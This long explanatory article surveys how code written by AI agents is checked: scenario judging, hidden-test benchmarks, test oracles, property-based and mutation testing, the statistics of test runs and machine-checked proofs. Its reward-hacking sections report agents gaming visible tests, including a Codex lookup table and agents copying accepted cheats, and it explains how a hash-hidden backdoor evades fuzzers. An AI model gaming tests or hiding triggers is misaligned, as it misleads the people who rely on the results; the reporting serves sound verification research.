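The team's answer was the scenario, a description of something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some data from training to test a model on later. Simulated users work through the scenarios, and a language model judges whether each run would have satisfied a real user. The team calls the result "satisfaction":

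satisfaction = (runs that probably satisfied the user) / (all observed runs)

If the judge accepts 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. McCarthy prefers this to a plain pass or fail because much of the team's software contains AI, so its output varies. He publishes no satisfaction scores and no count of the faults that customers found later, so readers can't tell from his account how well the method works.

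The software also has to work with outside services, which limit how fast anyone can send requests. The team had agents build working copies of six: Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes a demonstration he saw in October 2025. As he understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write an imitation. The imitation was meant to be fully compatible with the most popular public code libraries for using that service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service. A copy can still differ from the real service in ways the team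 didn't check, and the real service can change after the comparison.

StrongDM released two of its tools. Attractor, its coding agent, consists of three documents that specify the program in detail and contain no code. Users are supposed to give the documents to their own coding agent, which writes the program. The other tool, cxdb, stores agents' conversations and results and has about 32,000 lines of code.

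Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) made the main criticism two days after McCarthy's article. A test is useful partly because the person who writes it makes different mistakes from the person who wrote the code. If similar models write the software and judge it, both may miss the same errors. The article also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. This criticism is strong against the AI judge but weaker against the rest of the method, because people choose the scenarios and the live services provide evidence that no model generated.

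Willison's doubts were about money. McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. By August, Osmani (2026) was advising teams that build such factories to keep reviewing code where automated checks break down (*Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*).

### How agents pass tests without doing the task

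"Return true" is a crude example of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far test results can overstate an agent's work. They set 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent received a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combined the features in ways that the specification also required. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test did both at once. The researchers' measure is

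Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, running a model from early 2026, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The worst gaps were in large programs, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size.

In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and looked them up when the tests ran. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

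Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed when combined, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also points out that failing hidden tests is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Δ is therefore a better measure of how misleading the visible tests are than of how often agents cheat. The difference hardly matters to someone who never reads the code, because the visible tests pass either way.

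Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's models would probably do better. Adding visible tests helped less reliably. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published in November, reports newer measurements from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report it or submit correct code anyway. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents (44%) broke it.

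Agents also copied each other. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Catching cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the team's records still cheated. Most of these results come from a single OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

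These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid put a faulty test in every problem and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the sentence that raised cheating so much fairly describes any project that merges code automatically once its tests pass.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

An agent can also mislead without cheating. Every test needs a way to decide whether the program's output is right, called a test oracle. Arithmetic is enough to check a sum, but deciding whether a customer should get a refund after 31 days takes someone who knows the company's policy. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) describes this oracle problem as a major bottleneck in automated testing that matters more as non-experts rely on AI-written code they can't check.

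An agent that writes tests by looking at the code tends to treat whatever the code does as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this leads to tests that enforce a fault. The researchers took 145 past changes to three scientific Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions.

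Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so anyone who fixed the fault would see them fail. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

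The procedure accounts for part of this. Like existing tools, it had the model revise each test until the test passed on the code it was given. Existing tools would also have discarded the tests that exposed the fault, because those tests failed. A developer who investigated each failure would do better, but would have to do some reading. When the researchers followed the bad tests through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% were still protecting their fault at the end.

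A better approach is to get the expected answer from the requirement, without looking at the code. Ma had models do this for real bugs, using only business requirements in ordinary language. The models' answers agreed more with the requirements than with the program, although their accuracy varied a lot between bugs and between models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes the same bias towards faulty code and also takes the expected results from a written description of the task.

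The ploeh blog's *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026) argues that, without human engagement, tests are "mere ceremony". This is a fair criticism of tests that only record what the code does, but it is too harsh on tests whose standard of correctness comes from a source other than the code.

### Methods that suit unread code

Several methods check a program on far more inputs than a person could work out answers for. An ordinary test of a sorting function might check that [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool checks it on hundreds of generated inputs. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing for AI-written code because the developer and the model may both miss the same special case, such as an empty list.

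The properties have to be strong enough to rule out incorrect code. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order", so for sorting the programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. For the rate limiter, a useful property might be that one customer's orders never use up another's allowance. Writing it down forces somebody to decide whether customers share a limit, which the ticket left open. Agents can also write properties. The developers of Hypothesis, a property-testing tool for Python, had Claude write and run such tests on its own and found real bugs in pandas, numpy and other widely used packages.

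Fuzzing needs even less of an oracle. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watches for crashes, hangs and memory errors, which are wrong whatever the input was. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those further. This works well for code that reads files or messages from strangers, but it won't catch a program that returns the wrong price without crashing. A lecture at the University of Cambridge therefore suggests combining the two methods, so that a person writes the properties, an AI writes the code, and a fuzzer or a theorem prover checks that the code satisfies them.

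Differential testing, which exposed hundreds of compiler bugs, can also compare an agent's rewrite with the program it replaces. This treats the old program's output as correct. StrongDM uses this method to check its copies of outside services. The new program will inherit any faults in the old one, and the comparison covers only the inputs tested.

The choice of inputs matters for any test suite. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a compiler that passed a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs. Zhao and colleagues then ran the compiler on 299 hidden tests, about half of them from the same suite, and it failed about 50. It handled nearly all the valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones that GCC rejects, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The original suite had only checked that valid programs worked. Running both the new compiler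 and GCC on invalid programs would have exposed the problem quickly.

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool plants a small fault in the program and runs the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the fault. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch.

Suppose the rate limiter accepts an order when n < 100, where n is the number of orders it has already accepted that minute. A tool plants five faults, one at a time, and the team has three tests:

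| Planted fault | n = 5, should accept | n = 100, should refuse | n = 99, should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ≤ 100 | passes | **fails** | passes |
| n < 99 | passes | passes | **fails** |
| n > 100 | **fails** | passes | **fails** |
| always accept | passes | **fails** | passes |
| always refuse | **fails** | passes | **fails** |

The first test catches two of the five faults, a score of 40%. The second test raises the score to 80%, and the third to 100%. But a sixth fault, which accepts an order whenever n is anything other than 100, passes all three tests. It would do no harm on a single server, because n would stop at 100. But if two servers updated the count at the same moment, n could jump to 101, and the limiter would then accept everything. A perfect score also does not show whether 100 was the right limit.

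Scores on real projects can be low. In the code that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, the existing tests caught 58.6% of planted faults in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. The researchers picked changes that the existing tests did not fully cover, so these scores are probably lower than the projects' overall scores. The method also takes a lot of computing because the tool must rerun the relevant tests for every planted fault, and the researchers generated 60,780 faults.

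### Lavigne's experiment

The programmer Peter Lavigne combined several of these methods to see whether he could use AI-written code without reviewing it. Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes his conclusion that he must always "verify" such code, by which he means confirming that it is correct, by reading it or running automatic checks.

He had an agent write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that replaces multiples of three with "Fizz", multiples of five with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Property-based tests checked the answers on many numbers. Mutation testing then made small changes to the code and checked that each one caused a test to fail. If each one does, the code can contain little that the tests don't cover. Another check looked for side effects, such as writing to a file, which tests of the answer alone would miss.

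*Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the experiment, quotes Lavigne's admission that setting up the checks "currently outweighs the cost of just reading the code". It also suggests checking a faulty property, that every multiple of three returns "Fizz", although the right answer for 15 is "FizzBuzz". An agent that had to satisfy this property would break correct code, so somebody has to read the properties carefully even for a program this simple.

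### Two products built on unread code

ShellSyntaxTree is a harder case, because a mistake in it can affect security. It is a parser, a program that works out the structure of text, in this case Bash and PowerShell commands. The AI assistant Netclaw uses it to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. If the parser misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed. According to *Software 2.0*, the parser's creator, Stannard, rarely reviews the code and had left Codex working on it unattended for about two and a half days.

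To check the parser, he relies on thousands of commands with known correct readings. The Bash commands come from real use of Netclaw, and he had the PowerShell ones generated from similar tasks. The parser can process thousands of commands in under a minute, so every change is tested against the whole collection, and new failures found in Netclaw are added to it. The parser also rejects commands that are too complex instead of analysing them.

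Stannard calls this "verification" because it aims to be exhaustive, but he admits that no collection can cover every command and that some updates break things. The collection also reflects the commands AI assistants normally type, and an attacker would write different ones. Stannard thinks people should read most AI-written code, and that his parser is an exception because its job is narrow, it is easy to check and its failures show up quickly.

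*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a broader attempt, in which agents used two financial software products as customers would, reported what broke, fixed it and merged the repairs. Over seven weeks they merged more than 1,094 changes at about 38 cents each. That is far below StrongDM's suggested budget, so Willison's worry about cost may not apply to every such factory.

Roy's best example of why tests written by the code's author are not enough is a service for trying out trading strategies on past data. It had 38 passing tests but did not work at all. The agent that wrote the code had tested the parts, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. When somebody did, it accepted jobs, but they failed immediately because the agent had never connected the service's data sources.

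The Kitchen Loop makes one agent write a "sealed test card", a list of exact commands and expected results that a user could follow. At least one step must check that the product rejects bad input. A second agent, running the weakest model available, gets only the card and a clean copy of the product. A weak model is likely to expose unclear instructions by getting stuck on them, where a strong model might guess what they meant. An automatic comparison then shows whether the second agent changed any product files. This makes some kinds of cheating hard, but the first agent still writes the card, so if it misunderstood the feature, the card may repeat the mistake.

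Roy also planted bad inputs to test the checks, an idea close to mutation testing. In one product, which reports on financial markets, some of the planted reports were true but out of date. For more than 70 rounds the checks caught only a third of these, and three AI models judged them inconsistently. Fixed rules for spotting out-of-date information raised the rate to 100%.

Roy's main result is "zero regressions", meaning that no merged change broke something that had worked before. He limits this claim to breakages that the automatic checks detected, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the other product, a missing access key left the demonstration tests unable to detect faults for about twenty rounds. The agents also found serious faults late, including made-up addresses for a trading service.

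### What a perfect test run proves

Suppose that all the tests are good and the program passes every one. Statistics still limits what this shows. Let p be the share of real requests on which the program fails. One test drawn at random from real use passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest plausible p, set this probability to 5%:

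(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 passes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a perfect run would have had less than a 5% chance. A service that handles a million requests a day could therefore still fail 300 times a day, or it might never fail, and the test results don't show which. Getting the bound down to one failure a day would take three million passes, or 25 days of continuous testing at 5,000 scenarios an hour.

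The bound also holds only if the test oracle detects every failure. If an AI judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The tests also have to resemble real use, and scenarios generated by a model may not.

Agents make the independence assumption especially hard to meet. If an agent keeps changing the program until 10,000 tests pass, those tests are no longer a random sample, because the agent has fitted the program to them. The fake C compiler would pass the same visible tests every time. A fair estimate needs tests that had no influence on the code, and strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the code changes. A team that merges dozens of changes a day may never finish the count for any one version. It can carry over some confidence from earlier versions, but only by arguing that the changes could not have affected the rest of the program.

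Testing alone becomes impractical for the most dangerous systems. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. The same calculation, with hours in place of requests, requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the popular alternative of running several separately written versions and assuming that they fail independently, because confirming that independence would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

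### Faults that wait for a signal

The 3/n bound concerns ordinary use, and an attacker's inputs are not ordinary. Suppose someone hides a line in an access-control program that lets in anyone who sends one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, about 1.8 × 10^19. A million random tests therefore find the right one with probability

10^6 / 2^64 ≈ 5 × 10^−14

or about 5 in 100 trillion. At a million tests a second, trying every number would take more than 580,000 years. The program could pass every test and have an excellent failure rate in normal use, and the attacker could still get in on the first try.

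Some tools do better than chance because they look at the code. A coverage report lists the lines that the tests have run, so it may show that one line never ran. Some fuzzers copy numbers from the program and try them as inputs, which could immediately expose a simple comparison with a secret number. An attacker can get round this by storing only a cryptographic hash of the number, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse. The fuzzer then has nothing useful to copy, although someone who read the code might still ask why an access check needs a secret number.

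## How does a mathematical proof replace reading, and what has been proved?

If a program contains a hidden line of code that lets in anyone who sends one secret 64-bit number, random tests will almost never find it, because each test tries a single input, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input. The hidden line makes the statement "only people with an account get in" false, so any attempt to prove that statement will fail, even if nobody guesses the number.

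Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a formal specification. A formal specification is a description of what the program must do, precise enough for a computer to process. Formal verification used to cost far too much for ordinary software, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind used AI agents to write such proofs about widely used programs.

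### A proof about a small parser

Suppose a server receives messages made up of records. Each record starts with one byte that gives the length of its contents, and the contents follow. The server stores a message of n bytes in a buffer, a stretch of memory whose bytes have numbers from 0 to n − 1. A parser then works through it:

1. Start at position p = 0.
2. If p = n, stop, because the message is finished.
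3. Read the length L from byte p.
4. If L > n − p − 1, reject the message, because fewer than L bytes are left.
5. Read the next L bytes, move p forward to p + 1 + L, and go back to step 2.

The sender chooses L, so step 4 is what protects the server. Without it, someone could claim a long record in a short message, and the parser would read past the end of the buffer into memory that might hold another customer's password. The specification rules this out:

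for every message with n ≤ 64 MB, whenever the parser reads byte i, 0 ≤ i < n

There are 256^n possible messages of n bytes, far too many to test. The proof gets round this with an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. For this parser, the invariant at step 2 is

0 ≤ p ≤ n

The invariant is true on the first pass, because p = 0. Now assume that it is true on some pass and that the parser does not stop there. Then p < n, so reading the length from byte p is safe. If the parser gets past step 4, L is at most n − p − 1. The last byte it reads is at position p + L, which is at most n − 1 and so inside the buffer. The new position, p + 1 + L, is at most n, so the invariant is also true on the next pass. The same argument applies to every later pass, so the parser never reads outside the buffer, however many records the message has.

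If the agent had written step 4 as "if L > n", it would have compared the length with the whole message instead of with what is left. Every well-formed message would still work, so tests with ordinary messages would pass. But suppose a 10-byte message has a first record with 5 bytes of contents and a second that claims to have 8. Since 8 is less than 10, the parser would read bytes 7 to 14, five of which are past the end. The proof fails at this point, because L ≤ n does not imply p + L ≤ n − 1. The example in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a library with almost the same mistake.

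The size limit can matter too. A programmer might write step 4 as "if p + 1 + L > n", which means the same thing in school arithmetic. But on a machine that stores numbers in 32 bits, a sum above about 4.3 billion wraps round to a small number, so a bad length in an enormous message could pass the check. With messages of at most 64 MB, the sum never gets that big. A proof about the real program has to account for wrapping, because the program uses the machine's arithmetic.

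### Why nobody has to read the proof

People and agents write such proofs in formal languages such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program, the proof checker, goes through them all. For the parser, one of the steps would be

0 ≤ p < n and L ≤ n − p − 1 ⟹ p + 1 + L ≤ n

If the checker accepts the whole proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it or how clumsy it is. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that all that matters about a proof is that it exists, as long as the statement is the right one. This suits language models well, because the plausible-looking mistakes that worry Spinellis can't get past the checker, and an agent that makes up a step only has to try again.

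People still have to read the specification. They also have to check that the proof has no gaps, because most proof languages let an author mark a step as unproved and carry on. The marker is "sorry" in Lean and "assume" in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. A simple search finds these markers, and a proof that contains them establishes its conclusion only if the unproved steps are true.

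According to Langley, how a proof is written can still matter in practice, because a very complicated proof can make the checker run out of memory and a badly organised one is hard to repair when the code changes. Neither problem can make the checker accept a false statement.

### What proofs used to cost

The standard example of how much work a proof used to take is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart). As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). According to the project's own retrospective, which Langley cites, the engineers spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and writing the kernel.

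Some tools automate part of the work. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes the simpler steps to a solver, but programmers often must supply invariants and other hints when the solver gets stuck. Most developers have never learned the logic this requires, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains. Formal verification remained limited to research projects and a few especially important programs, such as the CompCert compiler.

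Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that, for most software, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving that there were none. He predicted that AI would make proofs much cheaper and that AI-written code would increase the need for them. People could then ignore the code as they ignore compiler output. He expected the difficult part to become writing the specification, because somebody has to decide whether the proved property is the one they wanted.

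When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an agent that could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert as its "project manager". Kleppmann thought that the process might be fully automated within a few years. Less than eleven months after his prediction, agents were writing proofs for more than a hundred libraries.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

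Most open-source libraries have no formal specification, but many have fuzz tests, so Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from those. Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds random inputs to open-source libraries through harnesses, which are small programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to the library's functions. Developers write these harnesses. A harness should not crash on any input, so "no input crashes this harness" is a natural theorem to prove.

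The pipeline that Lim and colleagues describe compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. The compiler adds checks that make the program crash if it reads outside a buffer. Without them, the program might carry on and the error go unnoticed. Proving that the small parser above never crashes would therefore prove that it never reads outside its buffer.

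The pipeline then combines the machine code with mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. From these, it automatically generates the theorem that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB. A Claude agent writes the proof in Rocq, and the checker accepts or rejects it.

When Claude finds a real bug, the theorem is false, so it patches the library and proves a new theorem about the patched program. Claude could easily cheat by making the program do nothing, because such a program can't crash. The scoring therefore penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. The pipeline also logs every patch for an audit, because the proof shows only that the patched program doesn't crash. It doesn't show whether the patch removed something useful.

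Lim and colleagues report that the project covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) puts the total at 180 million. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), compares the 600,000 lines with a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. One line of C often becomes several instructions, so these proofs are much longer relative to the source code than seL4's. Nobody has to read or maintain them by hand, so their length mainly adds computing time.

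Claude also found hundreds of bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some had gone undetected for years in libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to produce. OpenNET's example is a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The bugs are evidence even for someone who doubts the theorems, because anyone can run the program on the input that triggers a bug and watch it fail.

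Some of the theorems cover more than the absence of crashes. For instance, a harness may compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that decompression restores every input below the size limit exactly. But each proof covers only the calls that its harness makes, so other programs may use the same library in ways that nobody has proved safe.

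Lim and colleagues put the token cost of writing proofs first among the things that must still improve before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. The cost recurs because each theorem is about one compiled program, and a new version of the library, or even a new compiler, produces different machine code that needs its own proof. Agents could reuse proofs for parts that several libraries share, but Lim and colleagues also list this as work to be done. The expense is probably easier to justify for a library that changes twice a year than for a product that its agents change dozens of times a day.

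### Proofs about Signal's encryption

Users of a messaging app mainly care that nobody else can read their messages, which is a more demanding requirement than never crashing. In November, Google DeepMind took on this kind of requirement with AlphaProof Code, a system of several AI agents that it applied to libsignal, the code behind the Signal messenger's encryption.

In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one agent, guided by people, writes the specification in Lean. A team of other agents then looks for proofs on its own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the approved specification. So the prover agents can't make their task easier by weakening the statement they have to prove.

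They proved four main properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper cannot learn the secret key that two phones agree on when a conversation starts.
- **Authentication:** the person at the other end is who they appear to be.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secret again as the phones replace their keys.

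The proofs cover PQXDH, the opening exchange that Signal designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means they assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key. Others are computational, and allow for an attacker with limited computing power who has a very small probability of success.

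Cryptographers had long proved properties of the designs of such protocols, but a program can contain mistakes even if its design is sound. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They work from the machine instructions for 64-bit ARM processors, the type in most phones, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the proofs.

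The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower count of over three million lines of proof. On either count, people have to check less than 1% of the material. But those 26,000 lines are still three times as long as the C code of seL4, and they need careful reading. The processor description can at least be reused for other programs.

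Schock (2026) writes in *AlphaProof Code*, a German news report, that the work took four weeks. Schock also reports that DeepMind tested the system by putting two previously repaired bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is much more informative than a failed attempt to prove the copy secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. But two bugs are a small sample, and they are little evidence of how the system would handle a subtle flaw that nobody had found before.

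The proofs are also limited to a small test program for one-to-one conversations and don't cover all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

### Ordinary PCs and a whole operating system

Few people run the RISC-V programs that Anthropic and Theorem verified. Most servers and many PCs have x86 processors, whose instruction set is much more complicated, and their Linux programs normally use the glibc standard library. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began working on the combination of x86 and glibc in mid-September 2026, using AI models and human experts, and published a first result six weeks later.

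Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates the extra difficulty with a function that glibc uses to compare two pieces of text before a program's own code starts. On the processor that Zellic chose, this function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent in musl, the simpler library that the RISC-V programs used, has 14 instructions and four jumps.

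Zellic's theorem covers a complete run of a program, from the moment Linux loads it to the moment it exits. It proves that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck earlier, while glibc is starting up. It also assumes one particular processor model, and that Linux grants the program the memory it requests. The theorem shows that such proofs are possible on x86, but it covers considerably less software than Anthropic's hundred or so libraries.

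In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. They proved, among other things, that the kernel does not crash. In the process, they found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the mathematical description of the RISC-V processor that the work relied on. The proofs do not yet show that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't leak data to another, which would matter a lot for an operating system that several customers share.

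### Writing the code and the proof together

All of these projects started with existing programs. An agent writing new code can choose a form that is easy to prove correct, and it can change the code when a proof fails. The risk is that it changes the specification instead.

*Maestro* (2026), a system for writing Lean code and proofs, deals with this by dividing the work among different agents. The agent that writes the code may edit only marked areas of the file, which exclude the specification and the theorem, and it is not supposed to attempt the proof. Its instructions put correctness first, then efficiency, then ease of proof, so that it doesn't write a slow program just because it would be easier to prove correct.

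Most products also contain parts that nobody can sensibly prove correct, such as a web page that should look good. One answer is to prove the core of the program and test the parts around it. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype of this approach, built with Microsoft Research. The team starts with a sentence in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." An agent reads the existing code, asks questions about unclear cases and records the answers, and two people have to approve the result. The parts that can be made exact become conditions in Verus that the coding agent's work must satisfy for every input. Tests cover the rest, such as outside cryptography libraries, and each result is labelled as proved or tested.

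In this scheme, people read decisions instead of code. GitHub Next warns against letting the model choose the specification by itself, because the model tends to choose conditions that are easy to prove and rule out almost nothing. GitHub Next calls this "vibe verification". It expects the scheme to shorten reviews, but has not measured the time saved.

The rate limiter from the beginning would suit this division. The rule for accepting or refusing an order is a few lines of arithmetic, and an agent could probably prove that it never accepts more than 100 orders a minute from one customer. The network connection and the database would stay in the shell.

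As part of the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows the language as implemented by CPython, the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter and CPython then ran more than 1.7 million random programs and agreed on 99.95% of them. The remaining 0.05%, roughly 850 programs, involved known special cases. The comparison was useful because the proof depends on a formal description of Python, and that description can only be checked against CPython itself.

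The other program, described in Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026), is a blogging site written entirely in Lean. Lean checks a few proved statements each time the site is built, while official test suites cover the site as a whole. Its developer calls it "somewhat" ready for production and only partly correct by construction. A little proof and a lot of testing may be what is realistic for an ordinary website for now.

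### How often do agents finish the job?

Results from 2026 vary widely by task. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents ported all of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, but they had a finished proof to work from. Starting without a finished proof is harder, even for small programs.

In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), Claude tried to verify a doubly linked list, a common way of storing items so that a program can step through them in either direction. Claude wrote both the Verus specification and the proof. The number of unproved assumptions fell from 75 to 11 but went no lower. All 11 concerned the link between the chain of items in memory and the abstract sequence it is meant to represent. Verus's final report was 45 items verified and no errors, so a manager who saw only those two numbers would think the verification was complete.

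The largest attempt is on CPython, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of C. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate its functions into Lean, test each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove statements about it. A second agent had to agree before a function counted. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code that needed checking. The share was 35% for the built-in types and 10% for the core of the interpreter. The remainder includes functions the agents hadn't started on as well as those where they had failed, so these percentages don't show how often the agents succeed.

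The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Agents often find bugs long before they finish a proof, because writing a precise statement forces them to consider cases the original programmers overlooked. The head of Claude Code got 16 bug-fixing changes in a similar way from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome that result but say such a run doesn't yet answer the question "is this code correct?" For a team that has stopped reading its code, an unfinished proof is a good way to find bugs, but the parts it doesn't cover still need tests or a reader.

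## What does a proof leave unchecked?

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification describes what people wanted. An agent could prove that the rate limiter never accepts more than 100 orders a minute from one customer, and the limiter could still be useless, because a limiter that refuses every order also meets that specification. The proof also can't show that the processor, the network and the unproved code around the program behave as it assumes.

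### A correct proof about a useless sorter

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output is in ascending order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list would pass a weak property-based test, and it also satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in order. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the proof takes one line and any checker will accept it. The usual remedy is to require the same items in the output as in the input. If that only means that every value in one list appears somewhere in the other, the program may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The specification must instead require every value to occur equally often in both lists. With both conditions in place, each input has only one right output, and the program that always returns an empty list fails.

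The team's first specification was incomplete. A specification can also be vacuous, which means that every program satisfies it. Most specifications have a precondition P, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition Q, which describes the allowed results. The verifier proves

if P is true before the program runs, then Q is true afterwards

Any program passes verification if its precondition P can never be true or its postcondition Q is always true (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, *VerusEval*, 2026). An impossible precondition can be hard to spot. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026). Kimina, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, was given a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) Kimina's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the precondition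 is never true and Lean will accept a proof of the false claim. *FaithformBench* also found that the better specialised translation models were at translating true statements, the more likely they were to repair false ones silently.

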